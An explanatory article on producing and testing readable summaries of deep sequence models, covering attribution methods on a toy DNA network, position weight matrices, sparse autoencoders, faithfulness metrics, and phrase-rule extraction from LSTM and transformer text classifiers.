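# Readable summaries of the patterns that deep sequence models learn

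## What a readable summary of a sequence model is, and what makes it faithful

A sequence model is a neural network whose input is an ordered string of symbols, such as the words of a film review, the bases of a stretch of DNA or the amino acids of a protein. Training adjusts the network's weights, often many millions of numbers, until its outputs fit the examples. In the process, the network comes to respond to recurring patterns. A network that predicts where a protein attaches to DNA will usually respond to the short string of bases that the protein binds, and one that sorts film reviews will respond to certain phrases. Each pattern is spread across many weights, so nobody can find it by reading them.

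A readable summary is a short description that a person can read in place of the model's weights, such as a list of phrases, a small table of letters, a rule, a formula, or an English sentence. Producing a summary is fairly easy, but it is hard to know what it is good for, because a summary can be true of the network, true of the world, or easy to read, and none of these guarantees the others. For instance, if a network has learned something false about biology, an accurate summary of what it learned will also be false about biology.

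### How text and DNA enter a network

Networks compute with numbers, so symbols must first be converted to numbers. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one, called its embedding. DNA has only four letters and is usually one-hot encoded. Each position becomes a column of four entries, for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. The sequence CGATAG becomes a table of four rows and six columns.

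Different types of network handle the order of symbols differently. A recurrent network processes one symbol at a time and updates a memory vector at each step, so its final state depends on everything that came before. A convolutional network slides a small block of weights, called a filter, along the string and computes a match score at each position. Further layers combine neighbouring scores to cover longer stretches. In a transformer, each position receives a weighted mix of the vectors at other positions through an operation called attention. Most transformers also add information about each symbol's position.

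Each first-layer filter in a convolutional network is a small table of letters by positions that can be read directly, but these filters do not reliably learn whole patterns unless the designer constrains the architecture strongly, according to *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), a review of networks that predict gene activity from DNA. Most methods therefore study how the output depends on the input instead of interpreting the weights.

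### Attribution scores for a six-letter sequence

An attribution score measures how much one input position contributed to one output of the model. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of signal. The output must be a single number, so if a network predicts a curve along the DNA, someone must first choose how to reduce that curve to one number. Nagai and colleagues warn that this choice can change the scores considerably.

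Four common methods are easiest to compare on an invented case. Take the sequence CGATAG and a tiny network that adds up points: 4 for a G at position 2, 2 for an A at position 3, 1 for a T at position 4 and 1 for an A at position 5. All other letters earn nothing. Call the total h. The output y equals h up to a ceiling of 6:

y = 6 − ReLU(6 − h)

ReLU is the most common nonlinear step in neural networks and replaces negative numbers with zero. For CGATAG, h is 8 and y is 6. The ceiling matters because real networks often saturate in this way, so once there is enough evidence, more evidence doesn't change the output.

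In silico mutagenesis changes one letter at a time and records how the output changes. *CROTON*, a paper on predicting the results of gene editing, describes the result as a table of the same shape as the input, with one difference in output in each cell. A six-base sequence has three alternative letters at each position, which makes 18 altered sequences. A 500-base sequence needs 1,500, the number *Cell-type-directed design of synthetic enhancers* gives for its own analysis. In the toy network, replacing the G lowers h to 4 and y by 2, to 4. Replacing any other single letter leaves h at 6 or more, so y does not change.

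Gradient times input avoids running all those altered sequences. It multiplies each input number by the slope of the output with respect to that number. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) explain the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if that input went to zero. With one-hot DNA, the product is the slope at the letter present. Here h is well past the ceiling, so the slope is zero and every letter scores zero.

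Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, repairs this by collecting slopes along the whole straight path from the baseline x′ to the input x:

score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. If the baseline is a table of zeros, h grows steadily from 0 to 8 along the path and reaches the ceiling three quarters of the way. The slope for the G is 4 until then and 0 afterwards, so the G scores 4 × 0.75 = 3. The scores always add up to the output at the real input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

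DeepLIFT, from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), gives the G the same score without an integral. It compares each unit's value with its value on a reference input and passes the differences backwards through the network, layer by layer. Through a linear step, each input receives its weight times its difference, which here gives 4, 2, 1 and 1. Through a nonlinear step with one input, the Rescale rule multiplies by the change in output over the change in input, which here is 6/8, so the G scores 4 × 6/8 = 3.

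| Position | Letter | In silico mutagenesis (drop) | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | G | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | T | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | A | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 | G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The last two columns match because this network has only one nonlinear unit, but they can differ in deeper networks. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function through different internal computations.

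All of these columns are arithmetically correct. In silico mutagenesis measures the effect of changing one letter while the others stay fixed, and for the A at position 3 that effect is zero. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT divide the whole output among the letters, and the A helps raise the output to 6. The scores also depend on the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) often use background letter frequencies as their reference for DNA. With 0.25 in every slot, the toy reference output is 2 and the scores for GATA become 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5.

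Some disagreements between attribution methods have no obvious resolution. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately, assigns half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a different method that also splits the output equally, and concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". That seems right. A table of attribution scores is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the method and the baseline, and in real networks the scores are also noisy.

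### Motifs, weight matrices and sparse features

Attribution scores apply to a single input, but biologists usually want the recurring pattern, or motif. A motif is a short sequence pattern that tolerates some variation at each position. Many motifs mark the places where transcription factors, proteins that turn genes up or down, attach to DNA. Biologists already had a standard notation for motifs, the position weight matrix (PWM), which is a table that scores each letter at each position.

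Building a PWM starts with aligned examples of the pattern and a count of each letter in each column. *BLAMM*, a paper on software for finding PWM matches, sets out the two remaining steps. Add a small pseudocount α to every count, so that no probability is exactly zero, and divide by the column total to get p(letter, position). Then compare with the letter's background frequency b:

PWM(letter, position) = log₂( p(letter, position) / b(letter) )

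Suppose twelve invented binding sites all have G, A and T in the first three positions, while the fourth position has seven As, three Ts, one C and one G. With α = 1 and a background of 0.25 for each letter, the matrix is:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 1.7 | −2 | 1 |
| C | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| G | 1.7 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| T | −2 | −2 | 1.7 | 0 |

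We score CGATAG by sliding the matrix along it and adding up the four entries at each position. The window CGAT scores −6, GATA scores 1.7 + 1.7 + 1.7 + 1 = 6.1, and ATAG scores −7. A score of 6.1 means GATA is about 69 times as likely under the motif as under the background, since 2^6.1 ≈ 69.

A PWM is easy to read because it adds up a separate score for each position, but this is also its main limitation. In *JASPAR 2026*, Ovek Baydar, Rauluseviciute and colleagues (2025) describe an open database with 2,633 of these binding profiles in its core collection. They note that the format treats positions as independent, although interactions between bases can be critical. For example, no PWM can express "A then T, or T then A, but never A then A". The format also leaves out the surroundings, such as whether a second protein binds nearby. A network can respond to both these interactions and the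 surroundings, so summarising it as a PWM may lose part of what it learned.

Language models had no ready-made notation, and their single neurons proved hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that represents the language model's internal activations using a few active features from a large dictionary. If h is now a vector of activations, the encoder computes a longer vector z = f(W_e h + b_e), in which training keeps most entries at or near zero, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of h from z. *Follow the Features* (2026) gives the usual training loss as the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values in z. Each entry of z is a feature,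 and its column in the decoder is a direction in the space of activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*; Anthropic's short account of the same work, *Towards monosemanticity*, reports more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons. The features have no labels, so researchers interpret each one by collecting the inputs on which it is most active or, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) also describes, by changing the activations along its direction and watching the output. Good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are real units of the computation, because in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a version whose decoder could move only slightly from its random start closely matched fully trained SAEs on reconstruction tests and sometimes beat them.

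### Local and global summaries

The scores for CGATAG are a local summary, which explains one prediction. A global summary describes what the model does across many inputs, for example "the output rises with the match to GATA, up to a ceiling". Identifying that ceiling takes several sequences, some below it and some above it, so the scores for CGATAG alone are not enough.

Most global summaries of real networks are built from local ones. A program computes attribution scores for thousands of sequences, cuts out the stretches with high scores and groups those that look alike. Someone has to choose what counts as high or alike, so a global summary can be wrong even when every local score is sound. A global rule may also hold on average but fail for the particular patient's DNA or sentence that someone cares about.

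### Faithfulness, plausibility and truth about the world

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties of explanations that NLP researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none. They give the example of a judge who receives a forecast that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached the forecast.

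Jacovi and Goldberg also show why a helpful explanation need not be faithful. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had no connection with what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings should not be used to test faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This rule is strict, but the argument for it is hard to refute, because raters can only check whether an explanation fits their own idea of the task.

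They also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A summary is shorter than the model and so loses information, which means the two will disagree on some input. Finding one such input proves little, and it is more useful to know how often the two disagree and on which inputs.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, offer a definition that someone can check. It has two parts, and both are relative to a stated family of interventions, meaning changes to the input or to the model's internal activations. Agreement requires that the scores predict the effects of those interventions within a tolerance ξ:

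| observed change − predicted change | ≤ ξ

An intervention is valid only if the model was trained on that kind of intervention or explicitly prepared for it. Otherwise, the observed change may reflect only how the model behaves on unfamiliar input.

The toy network shows how much depends on the family of interventions. Replace letters of CGATAG with letters that earn no points, and predict the drop in output by adding up the scores of the replaced letters:

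| Letters replaced | Observed drop | Predicted from in silico mutagenesis | Predicted from integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| First A | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| G and first A | 4 | 2 | 4.5 |
| G, A, T and A | 6 | 2 | 6 |

For single replacements, the mutagenesis scores are necessarily exact, while integrated gradients is off by as much as 1.5. For the double replacement, integrated gradients is off by 0.5 and mutagenesis by 2. With a tolerance of 1, neither method passes on all four rows. The claim that a set of scores is faithful is therefore incomplete unless the interventions are specified.

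Validity is harder to settle. An all-zero baseline fails the condition because a column of four zeros represents no DNA letter, and a network trained only on one-hot sequences has never received one. A mutated sequence does consist of DNA letters, but a network trained on natural genomes was trained on few of the mutants that researchers give it, and Nagai and colleagues report that such networks can behave inconsistently under genetic changes even when they predict natural sequences well. Madsen and colleagues meet the condition by training their own language model with hidden tokens, so that its training includes inputs with missing words. Most networks were not trained this way, so a great many analyses of them would fail under a strict reading of the definition. It seems more sensible to follow Jacovi and Goldberg and ask how far an intervention's inputs differ from the training data.

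A summary can meet both conditions even if the network is wrong. Schreiber (2026), in *Tangermeme*, compared two networks that both predict where the protein MYC binds. At MYC's binding sites, the high-scoring stretches for BPNet were almost all copies of MYC's own motif, while those for Beluga included many other motifs associated with how open the DNA is to proteins in general. Both descriptions could be faithful. If so, at least one network predicts MYC binding partly from features that accompany it, and a correct summary would mislead a biologist who assumed that MYC recognises all the motifs on Beluga's list.

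### How researchers test a summary

If a summary can make predictions itself, as a rule list or a formula can, the natural measure is fidelity, or how often its output matches the model's. For summaries that can't make predictions, Jacovi and Goldberg note a version in which people read the explanation and try to guess the model's decision. This is a legitimate use of human readers because their guesses can be checked against the model's decision, regardless of their opinion of the explanation.

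Fidelity depends heavily on the choice of test inputs. Suppose we summarize the toy network by its point system without the ceiling. Over all 4,096 six-letter sequences, the summary matches the network's output on 3,984, a fidelity of 97.3%. The 112 failures all have G and A at positions 2 and 3 and at least one of the other two scoring letters. These sequences closely resemble GATA, so they are the ones that anybody studying GATA would care about.

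Tests of necessity remove the part of the input that the summary marks as important and check whether the output falls. For text, the usual measure is comprehensiveness. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, compute it by deleting the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens in turn and averaging the fall in the probability of the predicted class. Tests of sufficiency keep only the important part and check whether the output survives. With DNA, researchers often insert the pattern into many random backgrounds and average the change in output, which is called marginalization. Even in a network as small as the toy one, a sufficient set can include a part that isn't necessary. G and A alone bring the output to its full 6, but the A on its own is not necessary.

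These measures do not always rank explanations in the same order. Chan and colleagues scored four explanations of how one network classified the review line "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". The explanation from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around a single input, ranked best by the fraction of tokens one must delete to flip the classification, and worst by sufficiency. Across their experiments, comprehensiveness and sufficiency were the best measures for distinguishing attribution methods from random scores. This is an easy test, and passing it does not show that a measure can pick the better of two serious explanations.

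Another approach is to construct data with a known answer. Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) made DNA sequences in which the positive class always contained both GATA and CAGATG and the negative class contained only one of them. They trained a network on these sequences and checked which patterns the importance scores highlighted. DeepLIFT recovered both, while gradient times input missed GATA. However, the experimenter knows which patterns are in the data, but not necessarily which ones the network learned. The network may have learned a shortcut, in which case a faithful summary would look wrong because it wouldn't match the known answer.

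Laboratory experiments can instead test whether a pattern exists in nature. *Single-cell spatial multi-omics and deep learning dissect enhancer-driven gene regulatory networks* compares predicted mutation effects with laboratory measurements on six enhancers, stretches of DNA that raise the activity of genes. Ovek Baydar and colleagues required that the motifs they extracted from networks be supported by separate experiments on purified proteins and DNA. A match is good evidence that the pattern exists in nature, but if there is a mismatch, the laboratory result alone can't show whether the network or the summary of it is wrong.

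## Phrase rules extracted from LSTM text classifiers

A list of phrases is probably the easiest global summary to read. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, produced such lists from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), then a standard type of recurrent network for text. The networks classified reviews and answered questions about films. For Yelp reviews, the positive list includes "hidden gem" and the negative list includes "won't be back". A ranked list of phrases can also classify reviews by itself, so its fidelity to the LSTM is easy to measure. Murdoch and Szlam instead reported how often the list matched the dataset's labels, which leaves the fidelity uncertain by nine percentage points or more.

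### One factor per word

Where a simple recurrent network has one memory vector, an LSTM keeps two, a cell state c and an output state h. At word t it computes three gates, fₜ, iₜ and oₜ, from the word's embedding and the previous output state. Every entry of a gate lies between 0 and 1. The network also computes new content gₜ, with entries between −1 and 1, and then updates its two vectors:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

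hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The forget gate f controls how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate i controls how much new content is added, and the output gate o controls how much of the cell state is passed to h. After the last word, n, the network computes exp(Wₖ · hₙ) for each class k, where Wₖ is a vector of learned weights. It then divides each result by the sum over all classes to get the class probabilities.

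Murdoch and Szlam split exp(Wₖ · hₙ) into one factor per word. The cell state starts at zero, so tanh(cₙ) equals the sum of the changes in tanh(c) from one word to the next. The exponential of a sum is a product, which gives word j the factor

β(k, j) = exp( Wₖ · [oₙ ⊙ (tanh(cⱼ) − tanh(cⱼ₋₁))] )

The product of the factors for all n words, called cell-difference scores, exactly equals exp(Wₖ · hₙ). A factor above 1 raises the score of class k, a factor below 1 lowers it, and a factor of 1 leaves it unchanged.

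Their weakness is that a later word can erase what an earlier word wrote into the cell. To allow for this, Murdoch and Szlam multiply each cell state by all the forget gates that come after it. If Fⱼ is the product of the gates fⱼ₊₁ to fₙ, the forget-gate score is

γ(k, j) = exp( Wₖ · [oₙ ⊙ (tanh(Fⱼ ⊙ cⱼ) − tanh(Fⱼ₋₁ ⊙ cⱼ₋₁))] )

An invented two-word review, "great once", shows the difference. In this example, the cell holds a single number, and the final output gate and the weight for the positive class are both 1. Reading "great" sets the cell to 1. When the model reads "once", the forget gate is 0.05 and no new content enters, so the cell falls to 0.05.

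| Factor for the positive class | "great" | "once" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell-difference | 2.14 | 0.49 | 1.05 |
| Forget-gate | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

Both rows are exact decompositions of the same output. The cell-difference scores include a large score in one direction and a large opposing one. The forget-gate scores are all close to zero, which better reflects what reached the output. But "once" now has the score of an irrelevant word, even though it is the reason the review is not classified as positive. This is because the forget-gate formula counts the erasure in the score of the erased word, rather than in the score of the word that caused it.

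In practice, Murdoch and Szlam found the cell-difference scores much noisier than the forget-gate scores. They asked one network which actors starred in the film *West Is West*. The forget-gate scores picked out "it stars" and the name Aqib Khan and stayed at 1 for most other words, while the cell-difference scores fluctuated throughout the passage.

### From word scores to ranked phrases

To score a phrase, Murdoch and Szlam find every place where it occurs in the documents and multiply the factors of its words there. They average these products over all occurrences, once for each class, and divide one average by the other:

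S₁(phrase) = average product for class 1 / average product for class 2

The score for class 2 is 1/S₁. Each phrase is assigned to the class with the larger score and ranked by that score. Suppose a phrase occurs three times, with products of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 for the positive class and 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1 for the negative class. The averages are 1.5 and 0.8, so the phrase is positive with a score of 1.875. The list doesn't show that the third occurrence slightly favoured the negative class.

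Because there are too many possible phrases to score them all, the search considers only runs of consecutive words in which every word has a factor above 1.1, meaning that each word raises some class's score by more than 10%. The resulting patterns are one to five words long.

The classifier goes down the ranked list, looks for each phrase in the review by plain string matching, and returns the class of the first phrase it finds. It does not need the LSTM to run, and a person can check any decision by looking at one phrase.

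Murdoch and Szlam adapted their method to question answering on WikiMovies, a set of more than 100,000 questions about films, each paired with Wikipedia articles that contain the answer. One LSTM encodes the question. Another processes the article, with that encoding attached to every word, and predicts whether each named entity is the answer. Murdoch and Szlam search only for phrases that end at the entity, and they allow a placeholder, ENT, that matches any entity. For questions about who wrote a film, the top patterns include "written by ENT" and "film adapted from ENT". Some patterns are oddly specific, such as "starring Ben Affleck" in the list for actors, which can return only one answer.

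### Accuracy against the labels

Murdoch and Szlam tested the lists on WikiMovies and two sentiment datasets, Yelp and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The Yelp test set has 38,000 reviews, and Yelp reviews average 160 words. The SST test set has 1,821 sentences from film reviews. As a baseline, they built rules from gradient scores, which measure how sensitive the network is to each word's embedding.

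| Test accuracy (%) | Yelp | SST | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
| Rules from forget-gate scores | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Rules from cell-difference scores | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Rules from gradient scores | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

Murdoch and Szlam write that the forget-gate rules equal or outperform the cell-difference rules on sentiment. The table supports this for Yelp, but on SST the forget-gate rules are 1.2 points worse, a difference of about 22 sentences, which could be chance. Forget gates plausibly matter more on Yelp, where reviews are long and later words have more opportunity to erase earlier ones.

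How far the rules fall short of the LSTM on WikiMovies depends on the type of question. For finding a film from its writer, the forget-gate rules match the LSTM at 88%. For finding a film's descriptive tags, the LSTM scores 58%, the forget-gate rules 44%, and the gradient rules only 6%.

The rules are not especially good sentiment classifiers. On SST, they score below Naive Bayes, an older method that adds up evidence from single words and ignores their order, which reaches 82.6%. The first-match design probably explains part of the gap. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018), a later paper that uses the same two datasets, reports that a linear model trained on short phrases reached 94.3% on Yelp, about a point below the paper's LSTM. Short phrases therefore contain nearly all the information needed to predict the labels, provided that the classifier adds up their evidence instead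 of stopping at the first match.

Murdoch and Szlam also list SST sentences that the LSTM classified correctly and the rules did not. The phrase "gets the job done" is on the positive list, but one negative review reads "it gets the job done — a sleepy afternoon rental". The positive phrases "is a great" and "happy ending" cause similar errors, the first in a sentence about a great subject that Hollywood squandered and the second in a sentence about an implausible ending. "Mess" is a negative phrase, but a positive review calls its film "a big, gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess".

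These errors occur because averaging over occurrences discards the factors that the words had in this particular sentence, and stopping at the first match discards the rest of the sentence. The LSTM uses both, so the list shows which phrases usually matter but little about how the LSTM combines them.

### How far the rules can agree with the LSTM

Murdoch and Szlam state that their WikiMovies rules approximate the LSTM with "less than 6% error". This figure is the difference between two accuracies, 80.1 and 74.3. Two classifiers with similar accuracies can still disagree often, because they can be wrong about different examples.

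For a task with two classes, the two accuracies do put limits on agreement. Let a be the accuracy of the LSTM and b the lower accuracy of the rules on the same test set, and let v be the share of reviews that the rules get right and the LSTM gets wrong. The share that the LSTM gets right and the rules get wrong is then a − b + v. On all other reviews both are right or both are wrong, and with only two classes, two wrong answers are the same answer. So

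agreement = 1 − (a − b) − 2v

Agreement is highest when v is 0, meaning that the rules repeat every error of the LSTM. It is lowest when v is 1 − a, meaning that they repeat none of them:

a + b − 1 ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − (a − b)

On Yelp, the forget-gate rules therefore agree with the LSTM on somewhere between 81.8% and 91.2% of the 38,000 test reviews, and disagree on between 3,344 and 6,916 of them.

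| Possible agreement with the LSTM (%) | Yelp | SST |
|---|---|---|
| Forget-gate rules | 81.8 to 91.2 | 63.5 to 88.9 |
| Cell-difference rules | 76.5 to 85.9 | 64.7 to 90.1 |
| Gradient rules | 60.3 to 69.7 | 55.3 to 80.7 |

On Yelp, the gradient rules are certainly less faithful than the other two sets. The ranges for the forget-gate and cell-difference rules overlap, so the accuracies don't show which of these sets is closer to the LSTM. On SST, all three ranges overlap and are so wide that the accuracies are weak evidence of fidelity. Each range's width is twice the LSTM's error rate, so label accuracy is a worse substitute for fidelity when the LSTM makes more mistakes.

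WikiMovies has many possible answers, so two wrong answers can differ. The quoted "less than 6% error" corresponds to the upper limit of 94.2%, which is the best case. The lower limit is only 54.4%.

How often the rules agree with the LSTM depends on how many of the LSTM's mistakes they repeat. If they repeat exactly half, agreement equals the rules' accuracy, which is 86.5% on Yelp. There is no particular reason to expect half, and agreement would have been easy to measure, since it requires only the two sets of predictions.

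### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu addressed the problem of context with contextual decomposition, a method that scores whole phrases and explains one prediction at a time. A person picks a phrase, and the method splits every cell state and output state into a part that comes only from the phrase and a part that involves anything else. The phrase's score for a class is the dot product of the class's weight vector and the phrase part of the final output state.

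The difficult step is dividing the product i ⊙ g, because the gate i and the new content g both depend on the phrase and its surroundings. The method writes each as the phrase's share plus the surroundings' share, then multiplies out. Ignoring constant terms, suppose i = 0.3 + 0.2 and g = 0.6 − 0.4, with the phrase's share first. The full product is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The method assigns 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to the phrase and the other three products, which total −0.08, to the surroundings. Any interaction between the phrase and another word is therefore attributed to the surroundings.

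Writing a gate as a sum requires splitting a curved function, and here the method averages over the orders in which the inputs could arrive. For two inputs, the first one's share of tanh(y₁ + y₂) is

½ [tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

Murdoch and colleagues illustrate the result with the phrase "used to be my favorite", which is negative although "favorite" is strongly positive. Contextual decomposition scores "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The four older methods they compared, including the forget-gate scores, rate "favorite" as negative or neutral.

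Murdoch and colleagues then searched SST for reviews in which a long phrase, between a third and two thirds of the review, has the opposite sentiment to the whole. A good method should give the positive phrases higher scores than the negative ones. They measured this separation with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which runs from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). The statistic was 0.74 for contextual decomposition, 0.61 for plain gradients, 0.58 for leaving the phrase out, 0.33 for integrated gradients and 0 for the forget-gate scores, which tended to rank the negative phrases above the positive ones.

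The forget-gate arithmetic can be correct despite that zero. The factor for "favorite" measures what the network wrote into its cell on reading the word after "used to be my", when the earlier words had already affected the gates. Contextual decomposition instead estimates what "my favorite" contributes apart from the surrounding words. The phrase list needs this estimate because it applies a phrase wherever the string occurs. Averaging over many reviews presumably removes some of the influence of context, which may be why the older scores still produced usable lists.

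Murdoch and colleagues test negation separately. They take the score of a phrase such as "isn't a bad film" and subtract the scores of the negating word and the part it negates. The remainder is the effect of combining them. Across the SST training set, these remainders clearly separate negations that make a phrase positive from those that make it negative. A phrase list can include "not worth the money" as a fixed string, but not the general effect of "not".

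Both tests use human phrase labels as the known answer, but Murdoch and colleagues' LSTM classifies only 87.2% of SST correctly and may have misclassified some of the phrases. The researchers also did not build a new rule list from the phrase scores, so it is unclear how much fidelity the scores would add. In *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*, a thesis that covers both methods, Murdoch (2019) concedes that the field has no agreed way to measure whether an interpretation captures what a model learned, and calls hand-picked examples that look reasonable "limited and unfalsifiable".

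### Skip-gram decision lists

Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020), in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, kept the rule list and measured its fidelity directly. Their method, UNRAVEL, uses skip-grams, which are word sequences that may have gaps, here with up to four words and at most two skipped.

The method scores each word by gradient times input and gives each skip-gram the average score of its words. It keeps the 50 strongest skip-grams in each document and then the 5,000 strongest across the training set. It rounds their scores to five levels: strongly negative, weakly negative, absent, weakly positive and strongly positive. PART, a standard rule-learning program, then learns rules that predict the LSTM's outputs on the training data. Sushil and colleagues compare these rules with the LSTM on test data.

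These rules can combine conditions, unlike Murdoch and Szlam's phrases. One SST rule classifies a sentence as negative if "feels" has a strongly positive score and the sentence doesn't contain "worst", "fails", or "bad" followed by a full stop. It covers 54 training sentences and matches the LSTM's prediction on all of them.

The SST list has 87 rules and a fidelity of 80.2%. Fidelity is measured as macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the two classes, which is close to the rate of agreement with the LSTM when the classes are balanced. Anchors, an earlier method that looks for words whose presence almost guarantees a particular prediction, reached 70.3% with ten rules. Those rules are easy to read, but they seem implausible because they include "the" as a sign of negative sentiment and "a" as a sign of positive sentiment.

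UNRAVEL's rules matched the SST labels only 71% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the LSTM. With those accuracies, the rules and the LSTM could have agreed on anywhere from 55% to 87% of examples. The measured macro-F1 between them was 80.2%. If we treat that as agreement, the rules repeated roughly four fifths of the LSTM's errors. Judging the rules by label accuracy would therefore make them look much less faithful to the LSTM than they are.

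The comparison with Murdoch and Szlam is less clear. The rules from Sushil and colleagues lose 13 points of accuracy relative to the LSTM. As they note, this is less than the older gradient rules lost, but it is more than the 11 points that the forget-gate rules lost on the same dataset. The two teams trained different LSTMs, so neither comparison is strong evidence.

A more serious problem is that UNRAVEL's rules take importance scores as input, so nobody can apply them to a new review without running the LSTM. The scores also refer to the class that the LSTM predicted. If "dull" counts strongly in favour of the predicted class, that class is very likely negative, so the score partly reveals the prediction that the rule is supposed to explain. On an artificial set of medical documents, two rules that used the scores reproduced one LSTM's predictions with 99.97% fidelity, while 26 rules that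 used only the text reached 83.2%. Sushil and colleagues attribute such gains to the extra information in the gradients, but some of that information may be about the prediction itself.

The rules still helped find a shortcut. Sushil and colleagues trained an LSTM to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from hospital discharge notes. UNRAVEL's 16 rules had a fidelity of 97.9%, and the first ones tested for the word "sepsis" in the note. The network had largely learned to find a diagnosis a doctor had already written down. Without the discharge notes, the list grew to 196 rules and fidelity fell to 77.3%.

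### What replaced LSTM scores for transformers

Transformers have no cell state or forget gates, so Murdoch and Szlam's formulas do not apply to them. One family of replacements still divides the output exactly among the words. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and passes it backwards, with each unit dividing its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) traces one of LRP's transformer rules back to recurrent networks. The rule treats the attention weights as constants, so a word gets no credit for directing attention towards or away from other words. The same omission gave "once" a score of 1. AttnLRP, a newer variant, gives half of the credit to the attention weights. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses AttnLRP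 to study errors by large language models, citing its faithfulness as the reason.

Film reviews are still hard to explain by scoring individual words. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested ten scoring methods on the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They rated each method by the difference between the probabilities of the correct answer in a necessity test and a sufficiency test, both of which blanked tokens by setting their embeddings to zero. On reading comprehension, their own method got 74.8 and random scores got 1.8. On IMDb film reviews, their method got 30.2, integrated gradients 11.1 and random scores 1.5. Results are probably lower on reviews because a review repeats its verdict in many places, so deleting a few words changes little. If so, no short list of words can be strictly necessary to the prediction.

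Contextual decomposition now has a transformer version. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) split attention much as the original method splits the LSTM's gates, keeping the products that involve only the chosen part and assigning the rest to the surroundings. They use it to find which attention heads carry out a task, so the result is a set of network components rather than a list of phrases.

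*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) finds important interactions between words without using the model's internals. It hides random subsets of the words, records the model's output each time, fits decision trees to the results and reads the important word combinations out of the trees. On IMDb reviews of 256 to 512 words, about 200 terms described the behaviour of a small transformer as well as the full set of trees did. The paper tests the fit against the model's own output on new masks, which measures fidelity directly, though only for one review at a time. The method also takes a lot of computation, with more than 16,000 runs of the model for a 256-word review at the paper's largest setting.

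*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest successor to the ranked phrase list. It translates a classifier's internal states into words from its vocabulary and records which words appear among the strongest at any position in the text. It then selects the words that best separate the classifier's own decisions and fits a small weighted checklist to those decisions. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) is also a close successor, and produces skip-gram rules for single features inside GPT-2 small.

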